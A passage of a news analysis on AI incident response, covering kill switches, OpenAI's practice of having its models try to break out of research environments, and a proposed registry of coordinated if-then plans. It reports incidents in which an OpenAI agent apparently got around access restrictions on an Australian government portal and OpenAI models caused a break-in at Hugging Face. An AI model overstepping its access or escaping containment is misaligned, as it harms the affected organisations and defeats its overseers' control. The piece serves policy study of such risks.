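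Control Room also covers research, where models run in closed environments. Once employees use a model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, and OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. Halting a model's output also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as starting a program on somebody else's computer. Stan cites experts who doubt that a switch is enough for large released models, because these run in data centres around the world that the developer may not fully control.

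OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, so the test becomes harder as the models improve. Governments could copy this practice. California took a step in this direction with an executive order of 18 September, which directs state officials to promote a kill switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. The checks should also cover the people involved, since the response failed in September even though the alarm worked.

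### Plans that nobody is paid to connect

A developer can rehearse its plans well and still leave everyone else unprepared. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, but the authorities learned of it only in September. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began treating trouble on its own servers as a security incident on 5 July, 16 days before it named its models as the cause of the break-in.

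Each leading developer has a plan for its own models, but few of the plans cover what a cloud company, a regulator or a rival should do. In a crisis, developers would be discussing this with them for the first time. Isaak Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. Transparency about the intended response matters as much as the trigger, because a cloud company needs to know whether a developer will ask it to cut off machines, and the developer needs to know whether the cloud company would agree.

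The gap persists for the same reason that developers underspend on security: most of the benefit would go to others. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, since a published plan weakens their position in talks with regulators and competitors.

Other dangerous industries have institutions that coordinate the parties involved. In the United States, a designated federal agency brings together the owners of each kind of critical infrastructure. Under the International Health Regulations, countries have to report certain outbreaks by a deadline. Nuclear regulators use a common scale for accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during an emergency. These arrangements developed over decades, often after disasters. *The coordination gap* argues that AI governance has to build them before a disaster, while acknowledging that AI incidents are harder to categorize.

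The paper's main proposed remedy is a registry of if-then plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios that the plans must address, and the registry's staff would look for gaps and clashes between the plans. A registry would also make comparison easier, since twelve organisations would need 66 conversations to compare plans in pairs but only 12 filings to submit them centrally. Organisations with good plans could get lighter regulation, public computing power or access to government contracts.

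Mengesha recognises that those rewards could lead an organisation to file an excellent plan that it has neither the means nor the intention to carry out. Others might then relax because the plan exists. The panel could also choose the wrong scenarios, or companies could persuade it to leave out the awkward ones. Cygnus illustrates both problems. More than 950 people took part in a scenario that began too late, and most of the resulting promises had not been fully carried out when the pandemic came. Registry staff should therefore give most of the credit for performance in drills and very little for the quality of the writing.

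Competition law is another obstacle. TechSpot reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit by publicly supporting slower development. Companies will be wary of discussing in private when they would all stop work. A public authority would give them some protection by convening the talks and keeping the records. Rivalry between states also makes a worldwide registry unlikely for now. Mengesha proposes starting with one country, one industry or a pair of allies such as Britain and the United States, using procedures that others could join later.

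The smallest useful version needs a set of scenarios, a few willing organisations, somebody to review the filings, and regular exercises. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with the main developers and could host it, although it would need new money and cannot compel anyone to take part. A first exercise could use the Hugging Face breach. Participants would receive only what each organisation knew on 5 July, and the organisers would time how long they took to realise they were all looking at the same incident.
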